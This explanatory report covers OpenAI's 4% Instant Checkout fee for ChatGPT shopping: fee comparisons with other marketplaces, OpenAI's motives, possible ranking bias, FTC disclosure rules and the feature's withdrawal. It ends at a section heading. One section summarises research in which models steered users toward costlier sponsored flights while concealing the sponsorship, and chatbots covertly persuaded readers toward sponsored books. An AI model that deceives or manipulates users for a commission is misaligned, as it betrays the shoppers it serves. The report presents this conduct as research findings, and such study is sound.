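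Marketplace Pulse estimated outside sellers' GMV at $575 billion for 2025, when Amazon's advertising revenue was $68.6 billion. That puts advertising at roughly 11.9% of GMV, within Marketplace Pulse's 10% to 15% range.

That is still too high as an average for sellers, because they don't buy all of Amazon's ads. The $56.2 billion was Amazon's entire advertising revenue for 2024, according to Sacra's *AI Agents vs Amazon's Ad Toll*. Amazon's results list sellers, vendors, publishers, authors and others as advertisers, and the total includes video advertising. Vendors sell goods wholesale to Amazon, which resells them to shoppers. Those resales came to another $255 billion in 2025. If sellers and vendors had bought all the ads in proportion to their sales, each group would have spent 8.3% of sales on advertising.

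The average seller therefore probably spent about 8% to 12% of sales on ads, or less if publishers and other outside advertisers bought a large share of the ads. These figures are worldwide, and American sellers may spend more. Marketplace Pulse's lower figure of 10% is a reasonable average. Its upper figure of 15% is too high for an average but plausible for a seller building its own brand, as many Shopify merchants are.

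The next table shows how the cost of $1 million in Amazon sales changes with the amount spent on advertising.

| Advertising, as a share of sales | Total cost on Amazon | Compared with $73,300 through ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | 2.0 times |
| 5% | $200,000 | 2.7 times |
| 8.3% | $233,000 | 3.2 times |
| 11.9% | $269,000 | 3.7 times |
| 15% | $300,000 | 4.1 times |

Amazon's advertising revenue grew 10.9% in the third quarter of 2026, still slightly faster than its revenue from seller services, which grew 9.4%, according to Digital Commerce 360. The difference is too small to have changed these ratios much.

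### Would a Shopify merchant have spent nothing on advertising?

Marketplace Pulse put ChatGPT's advertising cost at zero because merchants didn't have to buy ads to appear in its answers. That was true of a single ChatGPT sale, but a sale on Amazon doesn't always involve an ad either. If a shopper scrolls past the sponsored products and buys the next pair of shoes, the seller pays only Amazon's 15% fee. Marketplace Pulse spread an Amazon seller's advertising over all of the seller's sales, including those that needed no ads, but for a Shopify merchant it counted only the sales that needed none.

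No Shopify merchant was likely to sell $1 million of goods through ChatGPT. At the end of 2025, stores got about 0.15% of their visits from AI search. A merchant with $1 million in sales would have made nearly all of them on its own site and would have had to attract those shoppers itself, often by buying ads on Google or Facebook.

Suppose such a merchant sells $990,000 on its own site and $10,000 through ChatGPT, and spends 10% of its own-site sales on ads. It pays $99,000 for ads, about $33,000 for card processing on its own-site sales, and $733 in fees on its ChatGPT sales. The total is about $133,000, or 13% of sales. An Amazon seller who also spends 10% on ads pays 25%. The merchant pays less because sales on its own site carry no referral fee. OpenAI's 4% accounts for only $400 of its total.

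Appearing in ChatGPT's answers could also cost money, even without ads. Marketplace Pulse pointed out that getting ChatGPT to recommend a product would be a challenge, with more than a million merchants eligible. Forrester expected merchants to face costs for managing their product data, and noted that agencies were already charging to prepare product feeds. Brands also pay Azoma to help them show up in chatbots. The 7% doesn't include any of this spending, and none of these sources estimated how much a typical merchant would need.

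Forrester's "about half of Amazon's cut" is therefore the best-supported version of the claim. It holds for a merchant in a category where Amazon charges 15%, if both totals include card processing and exclude advertising. Marketplace Pulse's larger gap is possible for a brand that advertises heavily on Amazon, but not for Amazon sellers in general.

### Walmart, TikTok Shop and Etsy

Amazon charges higher fees than some other marketplaces. The Walmart rates below come from Walmart's *Pricing*, and the TikTok Shop and Etsy rates come from Marketplace Pulse.

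| Marketplace | Percentage fee | Date of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 15% on most goods, 8% on consumer electronics, 6% on personal computers | March 2026 |
| TikTok Shop | 8% | January 2026 |
| Etsy | 6.5% | January 2026 |

Walmart's rates are close to Amazon's in most categories, but Walmart charges no monthly fee and takes 15% instead of 17% on clothes priced above $20. On a $500 computer, Walmart would take $30.00, compared with $34.80 in fees for the same sale through ChatGPT.

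Some of Walmart's rates may have fallen since. Thrift (2026) reports in *Walmart Marketplace Cut Referral Fees in 14 Categories* that Walmart cut its fees in those categories on 22 June 2026 without announcing it, with the largest cuts in clothing, consumer electronics and home goods. Walmart's *Marketplace Newsletter* (2026) for that month neither confirms nor rules out these cuts. It offered up to 75% off referral fees, but only as a temporary discount of at most 90 days for each eligible item.

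How ChatGPT's fees compare with TikTok Shop's and Etsy's depends on whether those marketplaces' rates include card processing, which Marketplace Pulse didn't specify. If Etsy's 6.5% included it, a seller would pay $6.50 on a $100 sale, less than the $7.20 through ChatGPT. If Etsy charged another 2.9% plus $0.30 for processing, the seller would pay $9.70. Jones's estimate that Etsy keeps closer to 10% to 15% suggests that its sellers pay more than 6.5%. On TikTok Shop, the seller would pay $8.00 if the rate included processing and $11.20 if it didn't. The Information was therefore right that TikTok cost more, but the difference may have been only $0.80 on a $100 order.

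Sellers on these marketplaces also have to work or pay to be noticed. Marketplace Pulse wrote that Walmart, like Amazon, sells placement in its search results, while sellers on TikTok Shop have to keep producing videos and other content.

### What sellers get for Amazon's higher fee

Amazon's biggest advantage is its buyers. In 2025, 754 million people bought something there, placing an average of 19.5 orders worth $57 each, according to ECDB (2026). Those figures multiply to $838 billion, close to Marketplace Pulse's separate estimate of $830 billion for everything sold on Amazon.

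ChatGPT's audience looked similar in size, with more than 700 million weekly users when Instant Checkout launched, but most of them weren't there to shop. In a Forrester survey from December 2025, 36% of American online adults under 30 and 11% of those aged 50 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month to look for products they were interested in buying. These figures include people who looked for products but didn't buy them through ChatGPT.

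Sellers on Amazon also benefit from its reputation. Forrester's *Amazon Accelerate 2025 Seller Event Takeaways* reports that around half of the American online adults in a 2024 survey said they trust a purchase made through a familiar online marketplace. That trust matters most to a small shop that shoppers have never heard of. People knew ChatGPT as a place to ask questions, but it had little history as a place to buy things.

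Under its seller agreement, Amazon bears the loss when someone pays with a stolen card, as long as the seller shipped the order according to Amazon's instructions, while a merchant selling through ChatGPT was responsible for chargebacks. If one $100 order in 500 involved a stolen card, Amazon's protection would be worth about $0.20 an order. That is a quarter of the $0.80 gap on electronics, but minor beside the $7.80 gap on running shoes. Sellers on Amazon still bear losses from other kinds of fraud, and Amazon can bill them for a buyer's claim when it finds them responsible.

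Sellers on Amazon give up much of their contact with customers. Amazon's seller agreement forbids them to send order confirmation emails and requires them to keep customers' personal data confidential and use it only as needed to sell on Amazon. A merchant selling through ChatGPT received the buyer's name and email address and, if it had permission to send marketing, could try to bring the buyer back to its own site.

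### Was it better value?

The store in the earlier example, with $70 orders and a 30% margin, keeps $18.67 per order on its own site after card processing. On Amazon, it keeps $10.50 after paying a $10.50 referral fee in a 15% category, so Amazon is worth its fee only if it brings in enough new sales to make up the difference.

If the store takes 100 orders on Amazon, it keeps $1,050, about what it would keep from 56 orders on its own site. For Amazon to be worth its fee, at least 44 of the 100 orders have to come from people who would not otherwise have bought from the store. With advertising at 8% of sales, the number rises to 74. For ChatGPT's checkout, it was 15. Amazon therefore has to bring in about three times as many new orders per 100 as ChatGPT's checkout did, and nearly five times as many with advertising.

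It may still be easier for Amazon to reach 44% than it would have been for OpenAI to reach 15% through ChatGPT's checkout. A store that doesn't sell on Amazon will probably never hear from someone who searches there for a kettle, because the search shows kettles sold on Amazon. In ChatGPT, a store that declined the checkout could still reach that shopper through the free link. For most merchants, the real alternative to paying OpenAI 4% was that link rather than a sale on Amazon at 15%.

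## Why did OpenAI charge when Google and Microsoft did not?

The best explanation is that OpenAI had no advertising business when it designed Instant Checkout. Google already earned money from retailers through ads and planned to sell them more, so it didn't need to charge a fee on purchases. OpenAI's chief executive disliked ads and preferred commissions on purchases. The company also badly needed revenue, but the 4% fee would have brought in a roughly estimated $220 million a year, less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI forecast for 2026.

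### What the rivals charged

In January 2026, merchants paid only the usual card processing fees on sales through Google's AI Mode and Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, at least "for now", according to PYMNTS.

The Information reported on 13 January that Google did not plan to take a cut of purchases and would instead sell retailers a new type of ad. That report is the clearest evidence of Google's plans, because Google's own pages do not show how long it would go without charging a fee. Its 11 January announcement of the checkout did not explain the fees, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, and its merchant help page and developer FAQ do not mention one.

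Microsoft was more explicit, telling merchants in a May 2026 version of its FAQ, "Today, Microsoft does not take a commission or affiliate fee." Tim Frank, its vice president for AI monetization, had gone further in April. He said Microsoft would not take a cut of any transactions, though it planned to charge a low technology fee for access to its services, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026).

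Perplexity's terms in early 2026 are unclear. *AI search engine Perplexity wants to create the next great shopping experience* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that the company took no cut in March 2025 and that its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, implied this would continue. In November 2025, Shevelenko declined to tell Dataconomy whether a new shopping tool would earn commissions or fees. Forrester listed Perplexity's prices, along with Google's and Microsoft's, among merchants' unanswered questions.

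In September 2025, more than three months before Google described its plans, OpenAI announced that merchants would pay a fee, so it did not choose a commission in response to free checkouts at Google and Microsoft. But Google's plan had been public for eight days when the 4% rate became known, and OpenAI still went ahead with the fee.

### A commission instead of ads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" in 2024, according to Search Engine Land. In March 2025, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, told him that a company serving billions of people would need advertising. "I hope not," Altman replied. In the interview, published as *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he suggested a 2% affiliate fee, a commission sellers pay to whoever sent them the buyer, on products people bought through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for compiling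 long reports. Altman said OpenAI would never take money to change a product's placement. He did not rule out ads, but the commission interested him more.

Altman gave a reason in another 2025 interview, quoted in Barchart's *Sam Altman is open to ads on ChatGPT*. He said that changing ChatGPT's answers according to who paid most would be a "trust-destroying moment", but that OpenAI could earn affiliate or transaction revenue without changing the answers.

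By August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was describing "Commerce in ChatGPT", in which OpenAI would take a cut of purchases. Discussing this plan in *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*, Palmer noted that only 20 million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, less than 3%, were subscribers. A commission was a way to earn money from the rest.

Altman and Thompson spoke again in October, days after the launch. Thompson said affiliate income would not take revenue from an ad business, because OpenAI did not have one. "That seems like a clear win," Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Thompson also said some social networks had dropped in-app checkout because fewer people bought that way. Altman said he didn't know why they had dropped it and thought in-app checkout was better for both shoppers and merchants, but he acknowledged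 that OpenAI might be "just wrong about this".

These remarks are good evidence of OpenAI's motive because Altman made the first of them six months before the launch, though he had an interest in presenting commissions as kinder to users than ads. The interviews don't explain why the fee doubled from Altman's 2% to 4%, or why it covered fewer sales than an affiliate fee normally would. Affiliate fees usually apply when a shopper clicks a link and buys on the seller's site, but OpenAI charged nothing for those purchases.

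### How much money was at stake?

Max Sinclair of Azoma.ai told ChannelX that OpenAI charged because it was spending $400 million a month more than it took in, which was "forcing their hand". He said Google could afford to work out later how to make money.

Sinclair's figure was too low. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, or $667 million a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on documents obtained by The Information. *OpenAI's Fast-Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses* gives nearly the same total from leaked accounts. OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, or $2.1 billion a month. So it needed money even more than Sinclair thought, but the fee could hardly have helped.

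Marketplace Pulse estimated how much people might buy through ChatGPT by assuming 3.9 billion product queries a year, a purchase after 2% of them, and an average order of $70:

3.9 billion × 2% × $70 = $5.46 billion in sales.

A 4% fee on those sales comes to about $218 million, which would have covered three days of the cash burn OpenAI expected in 2026.

The $218 million from the fee would also be small beside OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts that revenue at $13.07 billion for 2025, so the fee would have added 1.7%. It would be 0.7% of the $30 billion OpenAI forecast for 2026, and about 0.5% of the more than $40 billion a year that OpenAI was bringing in by August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

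The estimate depends on some loose assumptions. Marketplace Pulse did not give a source for the 3.9 billion queries. That is fewer than six a year for each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, so the number could be too low. A shopper may also ask several questions before buying one item, which would make 2% too high. The fee applied only when the merchant had accepted it and the shopper was in the United States. The table shows how much each assumption affects the estimate.

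| Assumptions | Sales subject to the fee | 4% fee | Share of $30 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace Pulse's | $5.46 billion | $218 million | 0.7% |
| 0.5% of queries lead to a purchase | $1.37 billion | $55 million | 0.2% |
| Half of the orders carry the fee | $2.73 billion | $109 million | 0.4% |
| 5% of queries lead to a purchase | $13.65 billion | $546 million | 1.8% |
| Five times as many queries | $27.3 billion | $1.09 billion | 3.6% |
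| Five times as many queries, 5% lead to a purchase | $68.25 billion | $2.73 billion | 9.1% |

The $220 million estimate looks optimistic for the first year or so. AI search accounted for 0.15% of visits to Northbeam's clients. If it had also accounted for 0.15% of Shopify merchants' $378 billion in sales, and every one of those buyers had paid inside ChatGPT, OpenAI would have earned about $23 million from its 4% fee.

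OpenAI hoped to earn far more than this from people who don't subscribe. Internal documents from early 2025 forecast $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and nearly $25 billion in 2029, according to MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads*. The Decoder reported that affiliate links were one option but OpenAI had not yet decided on a method. In November 2025 the company expected shopping and advertising products to bring in about 20% of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*. The Information reported a projection of $110 billion from non-paying users through 2030, presumably including shopping.

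A 4% commission could not have met those targets. To earn $1 billion, OpenAI would have needed $25 billion in sales, more than four times Marketplace Pulse's estimate. Earning $25 billion would have required $625 billion in sales, more than outside sellers sold on Amazon worldwide in 2025. A 4% fee on everything Shopify's merchants sold that year, across all channels, would have raised only $15 billion. Ads had to supply most of the money, and by April 2026 OpenAI was forecasting $2.5 billion from them for that year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

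The need for revenue explains why OpenAI wanted to make money from shopping, but not why it charged so early for so little. The fee may have been useful for raising money. In early 2026 OpenAI was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion, and a working commission, however small, would have shown investors that free users could bring in income. This is a guess, and none of the reporting on the fee confirms it.

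### Why Google could leave purchases free

On the day Instant Checkout launched, Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) doubted that Google could charge enough for purchases inside a chatbot to replace any lost income from sending people to other websites.

A commission could also have reduced Google's ad revenue. The store with $70 orders and a 30% margin keeps $18.67 per order after card processing, so that is the most it can spend on advertising to win a sale without losing money. If Google took a 4% commission, or $2.80, that limit would fall to $15.87. Google would gain the commission, but retailers would bid less for its ads. OpenAI had no ad revenue to lose at launch, though it was preparing to test ads by the time the 4% rate became public.

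In February 2026, shoppers could buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside Gemini, and Google was testing new ads in AI Mode, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Pushes AI Shopping Features in Search and Gemini Chatbot*. One ad format, Direct Offers, lets brands show discounts to people who may be about to buy. Google had tried charging commissions on shopping many years earlier, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Why Shopping has Become the Biggest Battlefield*.

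Marketplace Pulse, by contrast, thought Google and Microsoft were probably forgoing fees to gain market share and would not stay free in the long run. This explanation fits Microsoft better than Google, which could keep its checkout free indefinitely if the ads sold well. Frank told Axios that Microsoft would keep its technology fee low to help the marketplace grow, and that he expected "a very high-volume marketplace in the future". Since he also ruled out a cut of transactions, Microsoft would be more likely to raise the technology fee later than to copy OpenAI's 4%.

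Perplexity, a startup without Google's or Microsoft's income, also took no cut in March 2025. Shevelenko said this was because users had to trust the company's intentions. Perplexity's example weakens any explanation based on who could afford to wait, because it shows that a shortage of money did not oblige a chatbot company to charge merchants.

### Charging merchants who could say no

A marketplace needs both shoppers and merchants, and each group comes for the other. If a fee drives merchants away, shoppers find less to buy and stop coming, which makes the marketplace less attractive to the merchants who stayed. So marketplaces often let one side in free. A shopping center charges its shops rent but lets shoppers in free. A new center may also give its first shops free rent, because nobody will visit an empty building.

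OpenAI followed part of this approach. Shoppers paid no fee, Etsy's sellers owed none for the time being, and Shopify merchants reportedly got 30 days free. But by that logic, OpenAI should have stayed free the longest, because it had more reason than Google to keep attracting merchants. Google already had product data and relationships with retailers from its search ads, and many shoppers had cards saved in Google Pay, as The Information noted. OpenAI was still struggling to get product data in order.

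Chris Jones of PSE Consulting concluded the opposite, telling ChannelX that the fee signaled confidence: "if you own the agent, you can price the outcome, not the click." Rolfe makes the same argument in *Shopify introduces 4% Agentic Commerce fee*. Confidence alone can't explain the difference between the companies, because Google also owned an agent but left its checkout free.

Economists call a stronger version of Jones's argument a competitive bottleneck. Merchants can sell through several chatbots at once, while many shoppers may use only one. If a shopper uses only ChatGPT, OpenAI controls chatbot access to that shopper and can charge merchants for it, whatever Google charges. Shopify gave merchants a separate switch for each chatbot, so they could use Gemini without giving up ChatGPT, and Google's free checkout was no reason to turn ChatGPT off.

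OpenAI gave up most of that advantage by keeping the free links, which let merchants reach ChatGPT's shoppers without paying the 4%. Jones's argument better suits a charge on every sale that began with a ChatGPT recommendation, which is closer to the affiliate fee Altman first had in mind.

OpenAI also lost merchants who never considered the fee, because charging it meant that merchants had to opt in to ChatGPT's checkout, while the free ones were on by default. Suppose 1,000 merchants qualified, 300 opted in to ChatGPT's checkout, and none turned off the free channels. Shoppers could then buy in chat from all 1,000 through either Google or Microsoft, but from only 300 through ChatGPT.

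## Could the fee have influenced what ChatGPT recommended?

The fee could have influenced which store ChatGPT sent a shopper to. When several stores sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. There is no evidence that the fee changed which products ChatGPT suggested, but people outside OpenAI had no good way to check.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

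The fee gave OpenAI a reason to have ChatGPT favor the merchants who paid it, just as an adviser who earns money only when the customer buys from certain sellers has a reason to favor those sellers. Altman had argued, correctly, that OpenAI could earn money from transactions without changing ChatGPT's answers.

Charging every Shopify merchant the same 4% limited OpenAI's conflict of interest. If two merchants sold shoes at the same price, OpenAI earned the same from either sale. Under paid placement, where merchants pay for a higher position, the platform has a reason to recommend whoever pays most. Commissions create the same problem when rates differ. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes online travel agencies that have a reason to make their chatbots recommend the hotels and airlines that pay the highest commission.

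The table shows what OpenAI would have earned from a sale in each case. The last row is hypothetical.

| ChatGPT chooses between | OpenAI's income |
|---|---|
| Two stores with Instant Checkout, both charging $100 | $4 from either |
| A store with Instant Checkout and a store with only a link, both charging $100 | $4 or nothing |
| Two stores with Instant Checkout, one charging $150 and the other $100 | $6 or $4 |
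| Two stores charging $100, one paying 10% for a better position and the other 4% | $10 or $4 |

A flat percentage therefore still gave OpenAI a financial reason to recommend stores that had accepted the fee, and to recommend expensive goods if shoppers were about as likely to buy them as cheaper ones. If three in 100 shoppers would buy the $100 shoes but only one in 100 would buy the $150 pair, OpenAI would earn more by showing the $100 pair. OpenAI also refunded the fee on returned products, so it earned nothing from shoes that shoppers sent back.

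The rate varied outside Shopify, since Etsy's sellers owed nothing at first. If a large retailer had negotiated a 2% fee, OpenAI would have earned twice as much by sending the shopper to a Shopify store with the same price.

OpenAI also had a strong reason not to let the fee influence ChatGPT's answers. The fee would probably have added less than 2% to the company's revenue, while much of its existing revenue came from people who paid for ChatGPT because they found its answers useful.

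### What OpenAI promised, and how it ranked stores

At launch, OpenAI called its product results "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". It said the fee did not influence them and that products with Instant Checkout were "not preferred". In the next sentence, it listed what ChatGPT considered when several merchants sold the same product: availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

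These statements describe different steps. ChatGPT first picks products, such as a particular running shoe, and OpenAI's promise covered this step. It then ranks the stores that sell that shoe, and Instant Checkout was a factor in that ranking. Kahn updated his launch article the next day to make the distinction clear. Jackson concluded that ChatGPT might rank stores with Instant Checkout higher, and Practical Ecommerce wrote that the announcement "seems to hint" at such a priority.

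Read literally, the promise was compatible with the ranking factor. But a shopper told that the fee "doesn't influence ChatGPT's product results" would probably assume that the promise also covered the choice of store. Among Shopify merchants whose free trial had ended, those with Instant Checkout were the ones paying OpenAI, so favoring stores with the feature meant favoring the merchants who paid.

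OpenAI said its reason was "to optimize the user experience", which is plausible because a shopper who can pay in the chat has fewer steps to complete. Etsy's sellers had the same feature without owing a fee, which suggests that the factor was not simply a way to reward paying merchants.

OpenAI did not disclose how much weight the factor carried. It did shoppers little harm if it only broke ties between stores with the same price and delivery time, but some shoppers would have paid more if it could outweigh a lower price. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, which is still online, says that the price in ChatGPT's first response usually comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest. If the shoes cost $100 at a store with Instant Checkout and $95 at one without it, and ChatGPT listed the $100 store first, the shopper would initially see $100 and would have to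 open the product's details to find the lower price.

The factor mattered only for products that several stores carried. A handmade mug on Etsy usually has one seller, but a popular running shoe may have dozens.

Amazon faces a similar choice when several sellers offer the same product, and it features one as the default in its Buy Box. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that the Buy Box heavily favored products that Amazon sold or shipped itself. Language models choosing among the same sellers gave more weight to ratings and price, even without being told to.

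Instant Checkout was a fairly short-lived factor in ChatGPT's ranking. In April 2025, outside data providers mostly determined the order of stores, according to PPC Land. OpenAI added Instant Checkout to its published list of factors when the feature launched, and *ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, a blog post by the vendor WiserBrand, listed it among five factors in early 2026. OpenAI has since withdrawn the feature, and its help page now lists only the other four factors.

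OpenAI also words its assurance differently in two undated versions of that page. In one, it says that ChatGPT selects products independently and that OpenAI's partnerships do not influence the selection. In the other, it says only that the results are not ads and refers readers to its description of how it selects products and merchants. This difference in wording does not show that the ranking changed.

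### Ranking rules, training and the "Buy" button

OpenAI could have influenced purchases through a deliberate ranking rule, training, or page design. Outsiders could have detected some of these more easily than others.

In the only documented case, OpenAI considered whether stores offered Instant Checkout when ranking them. A merchant could have measured the effect by switching the ChatGPT channel off for a week, keeping its prices the same, and asking ChatGPT each question many times to see whether its store dropped below competitors. OpenAI's Michelle Fradin told Fortune (2025) that the recommendations were entirely AI-driven and followed no fixed formula.

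Such a test would have shown whether Instant Checkout helped a store's position, but not whether OpenAI favored the feature for its convenience or for the fee. Shopify's free trial could have helped separate the two, because a store had the same "Buy" button before and after its trial ended but owed the 4% only afterwards. If stores tended to move up when their trials ended, convenience could not have been the reason. Few stores could have finished their trials before OpenAI withdrew the feature.

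A platform can also favor a product without changing how it ranks products, so someone who checked only the ranking would not find the bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks shoppers about a quality in which the sponsored product excels. It might ask about battery life but never about weight. The shopper answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best fits the answers, though another would have suited the shopper better.

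Suppose OpenAI trained its system to recommend products that people went on to buy. Of 1,000 shoppers who see a "Buy" button, 30 buy in the chat. Of another 1,000 who see a link to an equally good product, 30 buy on the store's website, but OpenAI learns of only 10 of those sales. The product with the button then looks three times as successful in the training data, so the system would learn to recommend it more often, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that and the data contained no information about fees.

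OpenAI has not said that it trained ChatGPT this way. The nearest evidence is in its merchant documentation, where OpenAI recommends including reviews and "performance signals" in product feeds because they improve ranking. That shows OpenAI is interested in how well products sell, but merchants supply this information, and it need not come from purchases in ChatGPT.

An outsider might have noticed ChatGPT recommending more products with a "Buy" button over time, but could not have identified the cause without access to the training data. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had begun taking more of its picks from sources with integrated product feeds. Better data could explain such a shift just as well as a commercial motive could.

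Ordinary model updates can also change what an AI recommends. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models choose among eight products in a mock online store. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of products to the top row.

The **"Buy" button** could have changed what people bought without changing what ChatGPT recommended, because even with a neutral ranking, shoppers may choose the product that is easiest to buy. Anyone could see which products had the button and count them, but measuring how many purchases it shifted would have required OpenAI's sales data or an experiment with shoppers. Of the three, the button was the most likely to affect purchases, because OpenAI advertised the feature to merchants as making a sale "faster and more likely".

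### Experiments with commissions and sponsored products

The following experiments show how language models behave when a company asks them to favor certain products, and how shoppers respond. None of them tested the 4% fee or ChatGPT's actual shopping results.

The experiment most similar to a commission arrangement is in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. In the instructions, the researchers told each model that its company earned a commission on certain airlines' tickets and encouraged, but did not require, it to favor those airlines. The model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsored airlines at random.

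Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. These were the averages for some of the newer ones:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Customers who seemed wealthy got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 left the sponsorship undisclosed in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%.

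Nothing suggests that OpenAI gave ChatGPT instructions like these about Instant Checkout. A model that has no information about a commission can't favor a product because of it. But the experiment shows that a few sentences in the instructions, which shoppers normally can't see, would have been enough to create that bias.

Shoppers may be able to protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and found that a short request of this kind removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. This remedy did not apply to harmful products, such as predatory loans, and shoppers have to suspect a bias before asking.

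*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers were asked to choose a book from a real Kindle catalog. A fifth of the books were randomly chosen to be "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

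| How the sponsored books appeared | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between the search page and the chatbot's neutral list was not statistically significant. Persuasion had a large effect, which the labels did not significantly reduce. When the chatbot tried to persuade people openly but without labels, only 22% reported noticing any bias.

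OpenAI's ranking factor was more like placing a book first than persuading someone to read it, which suggests a modest effect. However, the participants were choosing between different books, so they had more reason to look past the first option than a shopper who has already settled on a shoe and is only choosing a store. The experiment also didn't test a "Buy" button.

### US disclosure rules

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explains how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies this prohibition to paid recommendations. The Guides are not binding in themselves, but the FTC can take action under Section 5 against a company that departs from them.

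Two of the FTC's examples resemble Instant Checkout. In one, a blogger reviews coffee makers independently but earns a share of the sale when a reader buys through a link. The FTC says the reviews should disclose this "clearly and conspicuously". In the other, a website ranks headphones. If manufacturers pay for higher positions, the ranking is deceptive even if the website discloses the payments. The website can earn affiliate commissions as long as it discloses them and they don't affect the ranking.

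By that standard, OpenAI could charge the 4% fee but should have disclosed it where shoppers would see it. The Guides call for online disclosures to be "unavoidable". Announcing the fee in a launch post would not have been enough, because a shopper could buy shoes in ChatGPT without reading the post.

The Guides require disclosure only of connections that people don't reasonably expect, so OpenAI could have argued that shoppers expect a company to take a cut when they pay through its app. But the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of consumers, and gives that as a reason to disclose commissions even when many people already know about them. OpenAI might also have argued that ChatGPT's unsponsored answers were not advertising, and so not endorsements. The Guides do not specifically address chatbots that earn a fee on sales.

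Counting Instant Checkout when ranking stores is harder to judge. The FTC also calls a ranking misleading if it places products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the website. OpenAI would have a reasonable defense if ChatGPT favored stores with Instant Checkout because shoppers found it convenient, but if it favored them because they paid, the ranking would have been misleading by the FTC's standard even with the fee disclosed.

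In July 2026, after Instant Checkout had ended, the FTC proposed a policy for AI companies. Under it, a company would probably be deceiving users if it steered a system's answers toward goals they didn't expect without adequately disclosing this. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal names profit as one possible motive, although the FTC presented it mainly as a response to hidden ideological aims. The FTC took public comments until 31 July.

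## Why did OpenAI withdraw Instant Checkout, and did the fee play a part?

The best explanation for OpenAI's withdrawal of Instant Checkout is that few shoppers bought through it and, after five months, OpenAI had connected very few of the merchants it had promised. The 4% fee was at most a minor cause. Sales also disappointed at Walmart and on Etsy, where sellers owed no fee at first, and most Shopify merchants never had the chance to accept or refuse the fee.

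### The withdrawal, from 3 to 24 March

On 3 March 2026, Shopify's chief financial officer told a Morgan Stanley conference that thousands more merchants would be able to sell through chatbots within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity To Increase E-Commerce's Total*. But the next day, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI products, told the same conference that Instant Checkout was "a very temporary moment in time", according to Mishra (2026) in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*.

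That evening The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling the feature back. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that shoppers would no longer buy from the product listings in ChatGPT's search results. Checkout would move to apps that companies such as Instacart build to run inside ChatGPT.

Some accounts date the retreat to 4 March and others, such as Chattergo's *OpenAI May Be Retreating From In-Chat Checkout* (2026), to 5 March. Both dates refer to the same article, which The Information published at 5:20 p.m. Pacific time on 4 March, when it was already 5 March in Europe.

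It is less clear when the "Buy" buttons disappeared. Forrester says OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, but Mishra was still describing a gradual move away from it on 23 March, and OpenAI's own announcement the next day gave no closing date. On 11 March, Shopify emailed merchants that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) explains that shoppers would pay in the merchant's own store, which might open in a browser window within the ChatGPT app, rather than through Instant Checkout. By 16 March, Shopify's web pages about the original integration led only to its homepage, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

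OpenAI wrote on 24 March that its first attempt at Instant Checkout had lacked the "flexibility that we aspire to provide", so merchants would use their own checkouts while the company worked on helping people find products. In context, "flexibility" meant letting merchants choose how to complete a sale. OpenAI did not mention in the post how much people had bought.

### Why so few merchants could join

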